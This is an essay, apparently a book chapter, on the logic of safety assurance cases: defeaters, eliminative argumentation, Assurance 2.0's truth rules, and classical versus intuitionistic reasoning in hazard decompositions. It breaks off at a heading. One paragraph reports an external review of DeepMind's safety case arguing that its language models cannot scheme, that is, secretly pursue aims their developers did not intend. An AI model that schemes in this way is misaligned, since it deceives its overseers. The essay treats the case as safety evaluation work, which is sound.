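The Nimrod inquiry supports only half of this argument. It shows that a safety case can fail because its authors were convinced in advance that the system was safe, but equally convinced authors could have listed a few weak doubts and dismissed them. Whether the method reduces bias is an empirical question. The method's supporters do not claim that listing doubts is enough. Diemert and his co-authors concede that it replaces the question of whether the subclaims fully support the top claim with the question "Have all doubts been identified?"

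### Industrial cases and the Large Hadron Collider

Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, of the Canadian company Critical Systems Labs, reported in 2020 on seven industrial cases that used the method. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each case in nodes, the boxes in the diagram. The four automotive cases had 149, 257, 484 and 513 nodes, the two rail cases had 40 and 95, and the industrial control case had 14. Diemert and Joyce found that the method increased confidence in the cases and helped independent assessors, but they presented these findings informally and did not publish the full cases.

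BlackBerry QNX used eliminative induction for the 2018 certification of its operating system. Auditors had accepted six earlier cases for the same product, written with other methods between 2010 and 2016. The company concluded that looking for doubts seems to make a case "more honest", though it may not help anyone trying to get an inadequate product certified.

The best-documented application concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Its beams carry enough energy to wreck the machine if they stray. A machine protection system monitors for failures and is meant to divert the beams into a block of graphite within 400 microseconds of one. Four engineers used public documents to build an assurance case for this system, with 506 nodes, 105 of them defeaters. This took them 91.9 working days, a trivial expense compared with the roughly 200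 million dollars that Viger and his co-authors estimate for the protection system.

One claim in the case is that a part called the beam interlock will pass on an order to stop in less than 100 microseconds. Under this claim, the engineers listed four failures that could block or delay the order. For one of these, damage to the line that carries the permission signal, they gave evidence that a damaged line carries no signal, and the system treats a missing signal as an order to dump the beam.

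Three CERN experts, who also co-authored the study, reviewed the result and confirmed ten defeaters that the public documents had not covered in detail. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier report on the same project by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, had described ten defeaters as unmitigated risks in the protection system. The later description is narrower and easier to defend, because CERN may have dealt with some of these risks in documents that the team never saw.

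Viger and colleagues also calculated that the team had found 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%. The experts agreed that those 102 were relevant and identified six more. The team had dismissed two of the six as irrelevant and written three as claims, and one was new. The figure is weak evidence about overlooked hazards, because a defeater that neither the team nor the experts thought of is missing from both numbers. The accelerator had also been running for years, and Viger and colleagues expect worse results for systems still under development. They did not compare the method with any other.

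A smaller finding may be more useful to engineers. Each of the four had written the branch for one subsystem, and the team later found six places, all beneath defeaters, where one branch relied on another. For example, the beam absorbers can take the heat of a normal beam, but someone asked what would happen if the particles were packed too densely. The answer was in another engineer's branch, on the beam monitors. Engineers can easily miss such dependencies when they argue subsystem by subsystem, much as the hazard decomposition for the control system left out combinations of hazards.

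The CERN case starts from an affirmative claim rather than from "the protection system fails". That claim divides into four affirmative subclaims, one for each subsystem, with the defeaters further down. The original version of the method did not allow subclaims to support a claim, but Diemert and his co-authors allow it because practitioners find it useful. What industry calls eliminative argumentation is therefore often a positive argument with a disciplined search for objections. It may be possible to automate part of that search. Viger, Murphy and colleagues had generative AI propose 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, and the developers of those cases confirmed a quarter of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or real errors.

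### An electric light

Bloomfield and colleagues give a small example in which the engineers do attack the negation of their own top claim. An electrician has installed a new light, and we want assurance that it is OK. We attach an exact defeater to "the light is OK", which is a defeater whose claim is the precise negation of the one it attacks. In this case the defeater is "the light is not OK" or, for short, "the light is faulty". Then we list everything that could make it faulty and refute each item. A fuller version of the example considers the bulb, the switch and the wiring, which gives this step:

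*If the bulb is faulty or the switch is faulty or the wiring is faulty, then the light is faulty.*

A positive case would join its subclaims with "and", because the light needs all three parts. The negative case joins its subclaims with "or", because one fault is enough to make the light fail. Bloomfield and his co-authors call this a disjunctive decomposition. Developers using their method must select it explicitly, so that assessors can see the choice.

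Suppose that tests show that none of the three parts is faulty. It is tempting to conclude that the light is not faulty, but this does not follow. A bulb and a dimmer switch can each be in perfect order and still be incompatible, so that the light flickers. The mistake is called denying the antecedent. It consists in reasoning from "if A, then B" and "not A" to "not B". To refute "the light is faulty", we need the implication in the other direction:

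*If the light is faulty, then the bulb is faulty or the switch is faulty or the wiring is faulty.*

This is the completeness claim for the list. With it, the refutation is short.

1. If the light is faulty, then the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty.
2. The bulb is not faulty, the switch is not faulty and the wiring is not faulty.
3. Suppose that the light is faulty.
4. By line 1, at least one of the three parts is faulty, which contradicts line 2.
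5. So the light is not faulty.

Classical and intuitionistic logic both accept this argument. It does not use the engineers' step from a faulty part to a faulty light. For a press with two brake channels, the corresponding step would be false, since the press can stay safe when one channel fails. A refutation could still succeed if the list of possible causes were complete. Bloomfield and his co-authors obtain the negative step by negating both sides of the positive one. They warn that this is invalid in general, but accept it where the implication holds in both directions.

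The positive case for the light needs the same completeness claim, in the form of a side-claim that only the bulb, the switch and the wiring matter. Engineers who use refutation therefore still have to do the hardest part of the work. UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) calls completeness the familiar worry about all eliminative arguments, and notes that some influential eliminative arguments have failed because of alternatives nobody could have foreseen.

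Eliminative argumentation at least lets engineers record in the diagram that the list may be incomplete. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) considers a program in which an automatic analysis of the code has found no errors. He attaches an undercutting defeater to the step from this result to "the system is acceptably reliable", because there may be errors in the timing, design or requirements that such an analysis cannot detect. The engineers still have to find out whether the list is incomplete.

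The fuller version of the light example shows how a doubt of this kind can lengthen a list without anyone having to refute "the light is faulty". It starts with a positive case, and a reviewer challenges the side-claim because parts that work today may soon fail. The engineers can answer for the bulb, a long-lasting LED, but they have not developed an answer for the switch or the wiring, so the doubt stands and blocks the top claim. They respond by redefining "OK" to include working for a stated period, and they extend the case to cover the future.

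### How "false" reaches the exact defeater

Bloomfield and his co-authors also propose rules for assessing each claim in a diagram as true, false or unsupported. The refutation of "the light is faulty" depends on two of them. The first, already applied to the redundant brake, leaves the conclusion of an "or" step unsupported unless at least one subclaim is true. Under the second, a claim attacked by an exact defeater is true if the defeater's claim is false, false if the defeater's claim is true, and unsupported if the defeater's claim is unsupported.

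A claim counts as false when tests strongly contradict it, so "the bulb is faulty", "the switch is faulty" and "the wiring is faulty" can all be false. The disjunctive step then has no true subclaim, which makes "the light is faulty" unsupported. Through the exact defeater, "the light is OK" becomes unsupported too. The rules therefore give the engineers no assurance that the light is OK, even if they have refuted every reason on their list and proved that the list is complete.

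There is a good reason for this restriction: if "false" could pass upwards through an ordinary step, the tool would deny the antecedent whenever a list was incomplete. The paper notes that the inference is legitimate when the subclaims are equivalent to the conclusion. But the tool cannot recognise these cases because it does not interpret the wording of claims, so the paper advises developers to use an exact defeater instead.

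In the light example, this means attaching a second exact defeater, "the light is not faulty", to the first. Three subclaims joined by "and" support it: the bulb is not faulty, the switch is not faulty and the wiring is not faulty. Completeness is the side-claim. All of these are true, so "the light is not faulty" is true, "the light is faulty" is false and "the light is OK" is true. The assessment is now correct, but the supporting argument is the ordinary positive one with two negations added. The same authors warn elsewhere against answering a claim A with not-A and then with not-not-A, because in classical logic "we have achieved nothing".

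A better repair would be to add a rule that makes the conclusion of a disjunctive step false when every subclaim is false and the developers have justified that the list of subclaims is complete. The published rules do not include one. When the report appeared in May 2024, the tool did not yet support refutational reasoning, so the gap is in the specification and should be easy to fix.

### From "not faulty" to "OK"

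The rule for exact defeaters uses double negation elimination. It makes "the light is OK" false when "the light is not OK" is true, which an intuitionist accepts. It also makes "the light is OK" true when "the light is not OK" is false, which is the inference from not-not-A to A. An intuitionist can accept the numbered argument above and its conclusion that the light is not faulty, but needs a further reason to conclude that the light is OK, such as Brouwer's law on triple negation when the claim under attack is itself negative. More generally, by Glivenko's theorem, any argument built from "and", "or", "if" and "not" can leave its classical reasoning to a final step of this kind.

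How the engineers ruled out faults in the parts also matters. If they screwed the bulb into another lamp and it lit up, they refuted "the bulb is faulty" by showing that the bulb is OK. With similar evidence for the switch and the wiring, they can use the positive step to reach "the light is OK" without removing any negations. If they only showed that a fault would contradict their other findings, they have "not faulty" for each part and need double negation elimination to reach "the light is OK".

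Arguments in both logics depend on the defeater being exact, meaning that it is the negation of the claim, and this is easy to get wrong in ordinary language. Bloomfield and his co-authors attack "the bulb is OK now but wears out" with "the bulb has a long life" and note that the developers should explain why one is the negation of the other. As worded, the two are not negations, because a bulb that is already dead fits neither description. The tool relies on the user to mark a defeater as exact, and then infers one claim from the falsity of the other. Calling the press "unsafe" might mean that the engineers know of a way it could injure someone, while calling it "safe" means that the risk of injury is below a stated limit. Refuting "unsafe" in that sense would not establish "safe" even in classical logic.

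## The case for classical logic with a preference for positive claims

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend reasoning classically and preferring positive claims, without making the preference a rule. Like supporters of constructive arguments, they want a finished case to establish "the press is safe" directly. They also want developers and reviewers to attack the case before relying on it, as supporters of refutation do.

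### The advice and its reasons

The advice comes from a short passage in the 2022 report about what developers can do when they struggle to support a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they argue for the opposite claim, or try to refute the original one, to understand the difficulty better. The passage then explains why a positive argument is still preferable in an assurance case, and which logic to use:

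1. It is better to establish that a system is safe than that it is not unsafe.
2. In logic, this preference corresponds to intuitionistic reasoning, which does without excluded middle.
3. The argument steps of a case are axioms, and an axiom can bring excluded middle back in by accident.
4. Checking every step for this would be very onerous, when it is already hard to insist that every step is deductive.
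5. It is therefore best to use classical logic, with an informal preference for positive claims.

They call the first point philosophical and don't argue for it. The second is only roughly right, because intuitionists also accept refutation as proof of a negative claim, and a classical logician can write a whole case without refuting anything.

Intuitionistic logic restricts the rules of inference but not the premises, so anyone who adds "A or not-A" as a premise can reason about A classically. In an assurance case, the developers write a new premise for every step. One might write, "If the press is safe when the guard is closed, and safe when it is not closed, then the press is safe." Few reviewers would query that, yet it depends on "the guard is closed or it is not closed". An intuitionist can accept this if a switch detects the guard's position. Without any means of detecting it, the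 two conditional claims show only that the press is not unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby use the hazard decomposition as their example, because nobody can know that a list of hazards is complete.

The burden of checking would depend on how the developers write the case. Agda checks automatically, but only cases that someone has translated into formal statements. For a case in ordinary English, people would have to inspect each step, and the case for the Large Hadron Collider had 506 nodes. Many justifications also refer to theories outside the case, such as a theory of what a certain kind of software testing can show, and reviewers would have to decide whether those theories must be constructive too. The fourth point is therefore convincing for cases in natural language, which are the ones Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind, but weak for cases written in a constructive proof assistant.

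The May 2024 revision repeats the advice almost word for word. Bloomfield and Rushby now call the steps "a priori premises" instead of axioms, meaning that people believe them because they understand the system and the claims, not because of a measurement. In 2022 they wrote that the absence of evidence could refute a claim. In the revision, only evidence against a claim or an exact defeater makes it false, and a claim without evidence is merely unsupported. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) still rely on double negation elimination to get from "not unsafe" to "safe", but their discussion of refutation does not repeat the advice.

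### Plausible premises and deductive steps

The advice belongs to natural language deductivism, a method that treats an assurance case as something close to a proof. The claims are sentences in ordinary language, and each step should be deductive. Unlike the axioms of mathematics, the premises need only be "reasonable or plausible", and the conclusion is then reasonable or plausible too. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the name as a criticism, to stress that this style does not adequately represent informal argument. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the name "with pride" because they are concerned with structured safety arguments, not informal argument in general.

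They assess an argument for validity and for soundness. In a valid argument, each step establishes exactly the claim that the next step uses. Their tool, Clarissa/ASCE, largely guarantees this because the two steps share a single box in the diagram. A sound argument must also have premises justified well enough for assessors to accept them as true, which only people can judge. If a subclaim reads "the brake stops the press within 0.2 seconds", but the engineers tested the brake on an unloaded press, the argument can still be valid but is not sound.

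Developers build the argument from five kinds of step:

- A concretion makes a vague claim precise, for instance by turning "the press is safe" into a limit on the yearly risk of injury.
- A decomposition divides a claim over a list, such as components, hazards or periods of time.
- A substitution derives a claim about one thing from a claim about another, such as the code from the design.
- A calculation works out one value from others.
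- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to evidence.

In the 2022 version, every reasoning step is a definite clause, a rule in which a conjunction of unnegated claims implies a single claim. The "or" steps added later also fit this form, because "if A or B, then C" is equivalent to the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". A claim may contain a negative word, such as "no" in "the software generates no runtime exceptions", but the logic treats the whole sentence as one unit. Because no step negates a claim, the method later needed exact defeaters.

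Side-claims are what make the steps deductive. If W is the side-claim, S the conjunction of the subclaims and C the conclusion, the intended relationship is:

*If W, then (if S, then C).*

"If W, then S implies C" is equivalent to "if W and S, then C", so a side-claim has the same logical role as any other subclaim. The equivalence also holds in intuitionistic logic, because a method that turns a proof of W into a method for getting from S to C can be converted into one that takes proofs of W and S together, and vice versa. Drawing the side-claim separately shows the reader what the step assumes.

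*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the paper that introduced the method, gives an example about software testing. Three subclaims support the claim that a test process is sound: the means of judging the results is sound, the procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the software that will actually run. These guarantee the conclusion only with an added side-claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the process. If the developers suspect a gap but can't yet describe it, they can add a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leave it without evidence. They can then continue working, and the unsupported side-claim remains as a reminder that the step is imperfect.

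### True, false and unsupported

The tool originally had to distinguish only between claims that the case supports and claims that it does not. When Bloomfield and colleagues added refutation, they needed a third assessment, "false". The table gives their rules for everything except "or" steps and exact defeaters. The rules for those two led to the wrong verdict on the electric light.

| Claim | Assessment |
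|---|---|
| An assumption that the developers have marked and justified | True |
| Any other claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| A claim about what a test or review measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim about what the measurement means | True if the measurement strongly favours it, false if it strongly contradicts it, otherwise unsupported |
| The conclusion of any other step | True if the side-claim and all subclaims are true, otherwise unsupported |
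| A claim that an ordinary defeater challenges | Unsupported if the defeater is true or unsupported; unaffected if the defeater is false |

The fourth rule, which also requires the measurement claim and any side-claim to be true, depends on how strongly the evidence E favours the claim C. One way to judge this is a measure that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War:

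*log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ]*

Suppose a sound brake would pass a certain test 99% of the time and a worn brake 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 1.1, and its base-10 logarithm is about 0.04, so a pass is almost worthless as evidence that the brake is sound. If a worn brake would pass only 1% of the time, the ratio is 99 and the logarithm about 2. Failing this second test gives a logarithm of about −2, which is strong evidence that the brake is not sound. Developers may use the measure without numbers, but they still have to consider how likely the evidence would be if their claim were false, so a positive argument in Assurance 2.0 includes some of the scepticism that supporters of refutation want.

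The control system with hazards H1, H2 and H3 illustrates the other rules. If the three subclaims and the side-claim are true, the top claim is true. If a new analysis strongly contradicts the subclaim that H2 occurs less than once in a million years, that subclaim becomes false, but the top claim becomes unsupported, because the system might still be acceptably safe with a slightly higher rate. If a reviewer instead attaches a doubt to the side-claim, perhaps that nobody has considered H2 and H3 together, the top claim becomes unsupported before anyone has looked into the doubt. Confirming the doubt would not make the top claim false either, because it would show a flaw in the argument and not necessarily in the system.

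One exception weakens the comparison with proof. Developers can mark a doubt as a residual risk if they judge it too small to matter, and Bloomfield and colleagues then assess the doubt as false. Suppose a system can tolerate two simultaneous faults, and someone objects that there might be three. The developers may reasonably decide that this is too rare to worry about, but they have not refuted the objection. The top claim can therefore be assessed as "true" even though a known objection to it is also true, which neither classical nor intuitionistic logic allows. An assessor has to read the list of accepted risks alongside the verdict.

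In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object that Bloomfield and colleagues' rules treat side-claims and subclaims alike. They propose that when the side-claim is true, the conclusion of a step should take the combined value of its subclaims, and that otherwise it should be uncertain. The two sets of rules differ only when the side-claim is true and the subclaims together are false. In that case, Bloomfield and colleagues assess the conclusion as unsupported, while Hafver and colleagues assess it as false.

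This proposal would fix the electric light example. If the bulb, the switch and the wiring were all in order, "the light is faulty" would be false and "the light is OK" true. For the control system, however, a slightly excessive rate for H2 would lead to the conclusion that the system is not acceptably safe. The proposal works if the side-claim establishes that the subclaims are both necessary and sufficient for the conclusion, which an ordinary side-claim does not do. Hafver and colleagues illustrate their method with a tool that detects cracks in images, but have not yet tested it on real cases.

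### A preference that nothing enforces

"Positive" describes the direction of the argument, not the wording of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument for "the software generates no runtime exceptions" positive because it supports that claim from below. An argument that assumed there were exceptions and refuted that assumption would be refutational, even if it used the same analysis of the code.

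The method encourages positive arguments by making them the default. A developer who wants to refute the negation of a claim has to mark a defeater as exact, which the assessor can see in the diagram. Ordinary defeaters are also supposed to be temporary. By the end, the developers should have answered them all or accepted the remaining risks, so that only the positive case counts and the old objections serve as comments.

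Engineers can still depart from the preference. Suppose the press engineers refute "the press is unsafe" in a separate report and cite it as evidence that the press is not unsafe. They then add a substitution step from "the press is not unsafe" to "the press is safe", on the grounds that the two mean the same. The step is a definite clause and is valid in classical logic, so the tool would not reject it. The assessor would see no exact defeater, and would have to read down to the evidence to discover that the claim of safety rests on a refutation.

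A tool that understood the claims might flag such steps. *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby's current web page about the method, reports that Clarissa can use a large language model to translate claims into logical notation and then examine their consistency, completeness and some aspects of how well formed they are. The page does not list a check for whether the developers established a claim directly.

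In practice, the preference is advice about style. It may still improve a case by leading developers to look for direct evidence of safety before they resort to refutation. But an assessor can't assume that the developers of a case followed this advice. Wherever the case goes from "not unsafe" to "safe", she could ask for a side-claim stating that anything not unsafe in the engineers' sense meets the agreed limit on risk. This would be useful even to a classical logician, because it would expose where "unsafe" and "safe" are not exact opposites.

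### The objection that safety arguments are not deductive

Asking which deductive logic a safety argument should follow may seem pointless if its steps are not deductive, and most practitioners do not treat them as deductive. *CoDefeater* (2024), which studies the use of language models to find defeaters, describes assurance arguments as typically inductive, meaning that the subclaims support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe current practice this way. Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram standard from the SCSC, leaves experts to judge how a successful challenge affects the rest of the argument. Deductivism has few declared followers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence in a case.

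The common practice has good reasons behind it. Hafver and colleagues trace the structure of assurance cases to Stephen Toulmin's 1958 theory of argument, in which a rule can support a conclusion and still have exceptions, as in the example of Harry from Bermuda. Safety engineers also use several kinds of non-deductive reasoning. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that no single mode of reasoning is enough for AI systems, and that engineers need deduction for formal limits, statistics for test results, inference to the best explanation for unexpected behaviour, and analogy for new systems that resemble old ones.

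Rushby (2017) says in a set of slides that an assurance case "cannot expect to prove its claim" because the world is uncertain and our knowledge of it is incomplete, so the overall argument is inductive. In his earlier paper on mechanised support, he argued that the reasoning should approach the standard of a mathematical proof even when the evidence is equivocal. These positions are compatible. Both sides of the debate accept that a safety case can be wrong, but they disagree about whether the uncertainty should be in the steps or in the premises.

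Bloomfield and Rushby want any doubt about a safety argument to lie in its premises. They argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the conclusion, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. An inductive step leaves the doubt unstated. Making the step deductive forces the developers to name the missing claim, which others can then investigate. Where the developers can't make a step deductive, the method allows an inductive one, as long as they acknowledge the gap and show that the risk is small.

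This works well even for some statistical arguments. Suppose a controller has run for 10,000 hours without a failure. We cannot deduce that it will run for another 10,000, because according to Bloomfield and Rushby the chance of that is only about 50% if we know nothing else about the system. But we can change the conclusion to "the chance of another 10,000 hours without failure is about 50%". The step then becomes deductive if we add side-claims that the test conditions match those in service and that the statistical theory applies. The uncertainty is now part of the claim, where the assessor can see it. *A Structured Approach* similarly requires a stated condition for the proper use of each mode of reasoning.

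The method is less helpful when the side-claim is as doubtful as the original step. Anyone can make an argument deductive by adding "these tests are enough to show that the press is safe". For a hazard decomposition, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that a competent team carefully followed an accepted method of hazard analysis. Such a team can still miss a hazard, so this evidence does not entail that the list is complete. The inductive gap between the hazards and the top claim now lies between the evidence and the side-claim. The doubt is no smaller, but giving it its own place in the diagram is an improvement.

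Arcadia Impact recently used Assurance 2.0 to look for such gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that its language models were incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists missing side-claims, unresolved defeaters, poorly defined terms and an "or" step among the problems. Two reviewers each examined the logic of one branch, element by element, and then criticised each other's work. DeepMind had not written its case to follow Assurance 2.0, so some of the findings are departures from a format rather than errors. No second team reviewed the same case without the method, so we don't know how many of the gaps ordinary reviewers would have found.

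A more serious problem for deductivism is that plausible premises do not always give a plausible conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways to calculate confidence in a conclusion. One multiplies the confidence in each premise. The other, more cautious, subtracts the sum of the doubts about the premises from 100%. For a hazard decomposition with three subclaims and a side-claim, each at 99%, both give about 96%. For an argument with 100 premises at 99%, the first gives about 37% and the second gives zero. The top claim can therefore be more likely false than true even when every step is deductive and every premise is very plausible. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute numbers and use them mainly to compare arguments. They rely instead on a much stricter standard for the premises, indefeasibility, which requires that no credible new information should change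 the verdict. Without that standard, deductive steps would give an assessor little assurance about a long argument.

Logicians have also developed systems for defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, one concludes from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, then withdraws this on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In classical and intuitionistic logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby considered defeasible systems but decided against them, because these systems determine what to conclude when premises conflict, and nobody should conclude anything from a safety case with an unresolved conflict, which is unfinished. This is a good reason for the finished case, but during a review their own tool behaves much like a defeasible system, since a reviewer can attach a doubt and a claim that was true becomes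 unsupported. The critics are right about how people examine a safety case, even if deductivism is a reasonable standard for the version that the assessor signs.

An engineer who replaces deductive proof with probability still has to decide how "the press is safe" relates to "the press is not safe". Standard probability theory treats negation classically. It makes the two probabilities add up to 100%, and gives "not unsafe" the same probability as "safe" when "unsafe" means "not safe". Bloomfield and Rushby use this when they define doubt about a claim as 100% minus the confidence in it, so they have a reason for classical logic that their advice does not mention. Someone who thinks missing evidence should count for neither side needs a different theory, such as Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows the support for a claim and for its negation to add up to less than 100%.

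## How a list of hazards brings in excluded middle

In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that hazard decompositions have "a somewhat non-intuitionistic character", and gave them as their example of a step that can bring excluded middle back into an assurance case. They did not show how the principle enters. If we write the step in logical form, we can see that this depends on how the developers word the completeness claim and on what they mean by "safe".

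### From "mitigated" to "safe"

In a set of slides titled *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, Valentin Cassano and Tom Maibaum, computer scientists at McMaster University, present the argument "All identified system hazards have been mitigated. Therefore, the system is safe." Beside it they put an argument that reaches the same conclusion from the premise that pigs can fly. Both arguments jump from a single premise to a conclusion without a rule that connects them, though the hazard argument sounds better because we associate hazards with safety. Cassano and Maibaum hold that every assertion in an argument must either be a premise or follow from earlier assertions by a rule of inference.

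Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, supplies the missing connection as an axiom. Slightly simplified, it reads:

*If the system handles every hazard in the set of all hazards, then the system is safe.*

A separate axiom states that if reviewers have accepted the hazard analysis documents, this set consists of H1, H2 and H3. Rushby considered a version in which the logic ranges over all potential hazards and picks out the real ones. He rejected it because it would suggest that an objective list of potential hazards exists, which he denies. He wanted the completeness of the list to remain a human judgement.

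In Rushby's axiom, "safe" and "handles" are uninterpreted, meaning that only the axioms constrain them. The axiom contains no "not", and the deduction from it is valid in both logics. Any dependence on excluded middle must therefore lie in the engineers' reasons for believing the axiom. Those reasons usually form an argument by refutation: if the system were unsafe, something would have to make it so, and we have listed everything that could and dealt with it.

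Cassano and Maibaum's slides contain another argument of this kind, about a system that shuts down a reactor when it gets too hot. Suppose the temperature became critical and the shutdown system did not respond. Then the tests must have been inadequate, because adequate tests would have revealed the problem. But the tests were adequate, so the shutdown system responds. Cassano and Maibaum consider this a possible misuse of proof by contradiction, unless someone has established by other means that the tests were adequate. They do not mention that the argument also removes a double negation. The contradiction shows that the shutdown system does not fail to respond, and an intuitionist would need more than that to conclude that it responds. A hazard decomposition can likewise go wrong in assuming that the search would have found any problem, and in removing the negations.

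### Weak and strong completeness claims

Let S(c) mean that the system is safe in circumstance c. Let H1(c) mean that the first listed hazard is present in c, and so on up to Hn(c) for the last. If the engineers have dealt with a hazard, the system is safe even when that hazard is present, so for every circumstance c we have:

*If H1(c), then S(c). If H2(c), then S(c). … If Hn(c), then S(c).*

These premises cover combinations of hazards. A circumstance with both H1 and H2 is also a circumstance with H1, so engineers who have studied H1 only in isolation have not established the first premise. If the design eliminates a hazard, the premise for that hazard is trivially true, because the hazard is never present.

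The engineers also need a completeness claim. The most natural one states that nothing outside the list makes the system unsafe:

*If not-S(c), then H1(c) or H2(c) or … or Hn(c).*

Call this the weak completeness claim. Together with the premises about the hazards, it gives the following argument.

1. If a listed hazard is present in c, then S(c).
2. If not-S(c), then a listed hazard is present in c.
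3. Suppose not-S(c).
4. By line 2, a listed hazard is present in c, so S(c) by line 1.
5. This contradicts line 3, so not-not-S(c).

In intuitionistic logic, the argument has to stop here, and no other argument from lines 1 and 2 can reach S(c). Saul Kripke showed in 1965 how to test what follows intuitionistically by using stages of an investigation. "If A, then B" holds at a stage when, at that stage and every later one, B holds if A does. "Not A" holds at a stage when A does not hold at that stage or any later one. Suppose an investigation has two stages, S(c) is established only at the second, and no listed hazard is present in c at either. Lines 1 and 2 are both true at the first stage, because neither a listed hazard nor not-S(c) ever holds. But S(c) is not yet true at that stage, so it does not follow from them.

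Excluded middle for S(c) completes the proof. If S(c) holds, the conclusion is immediate, and if not-S(c) holds, S(c) follows from lines 2 and 1. The engineers do not need the principle for any other statement. For an intuitionist, however, granting it for S(c) is a large concession. Lines 1 and 2 rule out not-S(c), so "S(c) or not-S(c)" can be true only if S(c) is, and a reviewer who accepts that disjunction as harmless background has already accepted the conclusion.

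A claim about all circumstances is harder to support. The weak completeness claim yields "for every c, not-not-S(c)", which is equivalent to "there is no circumstance in which the system is unsafe". If the number of circumstances is finite, this refutes the statement "it is not true that the system is safe in every circumstance". But a press can run at infinitely many speeds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a double negation inside "for all" cannot be moved outside it. So if "safe" means safe in every circumstance, an intuitionist may be unable to conclude even that the press is "not unsafe".

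A different completeness claim avoids the whole problem:

*H1(c) or H2(c) or … or Hn(c) or S(c).*

This is the strong completeness claim. If one of the hazards is present, S(c) follows by line 1, and otherwise the last option gives S(c). The two completeness claims are equivalent in classical logic. In intuitionistic logic, the strong claim implies the weak one, because not-S(c) rules out the last option, but the weak claim does not imply the strong one.

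| | Weak completeness claim | Strong completeness claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | If the system is unsafe in c, a listed hazard is present | A listed hazard is present in c, or the system is safe in c |
| Intuitionistic result | Not-not-S(c) | S(c) |
| Classical result | S(c) | S(c) |
| Evidence for circumstances without a listed hazard | Reasons to think that nothing else makes the system unsafe | Reasons to think that the system is safe |

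Engineers can often establish the strong claim by showing that the system is safe when none of the listed hazards is present and providing a way to tell whether any of them is. They then rely on excluded middle for the hazards rather than for safety, and a sensor may be able to justify its use there.

Some hazards make this difficult. *What is System Safety?* lists hazards for a communications bus, the shared line over which a vehicle's components exchange messages. One is "Lost(msg)", which a receiver can be designed to detect, and another is "NOT Integrity(Bus)". As with the press guard, designers who rely on "the bus has integrity or it does not" bring in excluded middle unless they can test the bus's integrity.

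Reviewers sometimes object to such an "or" for other reasons. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists "Either the communications system will work or it won't" as an example of a logical defeater for small drones. The objection is that communications might work most of the time but fail at a crucial moment. If "won't" means that the radio never works, the sentence leaves out a radio that fails for ten seconds, and a classical logician would reject it too. If it means "won't work throughout the flight", the sentence is an instance of excluded middle, and only an intuitionist would object.

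### Positive and negative definitions of safety

The weak completeness claim is enough if "safe" is a negative term. Let S(c) mean that no harm occurs in c. Line 5 of the argument then contains three negations, which reduce to one by Brouwer's law, so the argument concludes that no harm occurs in c. The engineers can also use a simpler completeness claim, "if harm occurs in c, a listed hazard is present in c". Suppose harm occurs in c. Then a listed hazard is present, and since the engineers have dealt with it, no harm occurs. This is a contradiction, so no harm occurs in c. The problem with infinitely many circumstances also disappears, because the argument proves S(c) itself for each of them.

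Engineers who define safety as the absence of harm therefore get what they need from the form of the definition, without having to tell in each circumstance whether harm will occur.

The main safety standards define safety negatively. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles, as the absence of unreasonable risk. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E defines it as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. None of these definitions, taken literally, requires a hazard decomposition to use excluded middle.

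"The risk does not exceed the limit" is a negative statement, and in both logics it means the same as "the risk is at most the limit". "The risk is below the limit" is stronger. To prove it, an intuitionist must find a margin between the risk and the limit, and refuting "the risk is at least the limit" may not provide one. In the control-system example, the subclaim that the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year is of this stronger kind.

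Other safety claims are clearly positive. "The motor stops within 0.2 seconds" means that there is a moment by which the motor is at rest. "Acceptably safe" may mean that somebody with the authority to accept the risk has done so, which requires more than nobody having rejected it. Cassano, Maibaum and Grigorova (2021), in *Towards Making Safety Case Arguments Explicit, Precise, and Well Founded*, argue that "the system is acceptably safe" should never be the top claim of a safety argument. They compare it with "the program is correct" in C. A. R. Hoare's logic for programs, which states, from outside the logic, that a certain formula has a proof. In the same way, they think, "safe" states that a suitable safety argument exists, and that argument must end in some concrete property of the system. On this view safety is positive, because an argument has to exist, and showing that its existence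 cannot be refuted would not be enough.

Assurance 2.0 treats each claim as a single unit, so its logic does not distinguish these cases. A reviewer has to read the definition of "safe" to find out whether a hazard decomposition needs excluded middle.

### A warehouse vehicle

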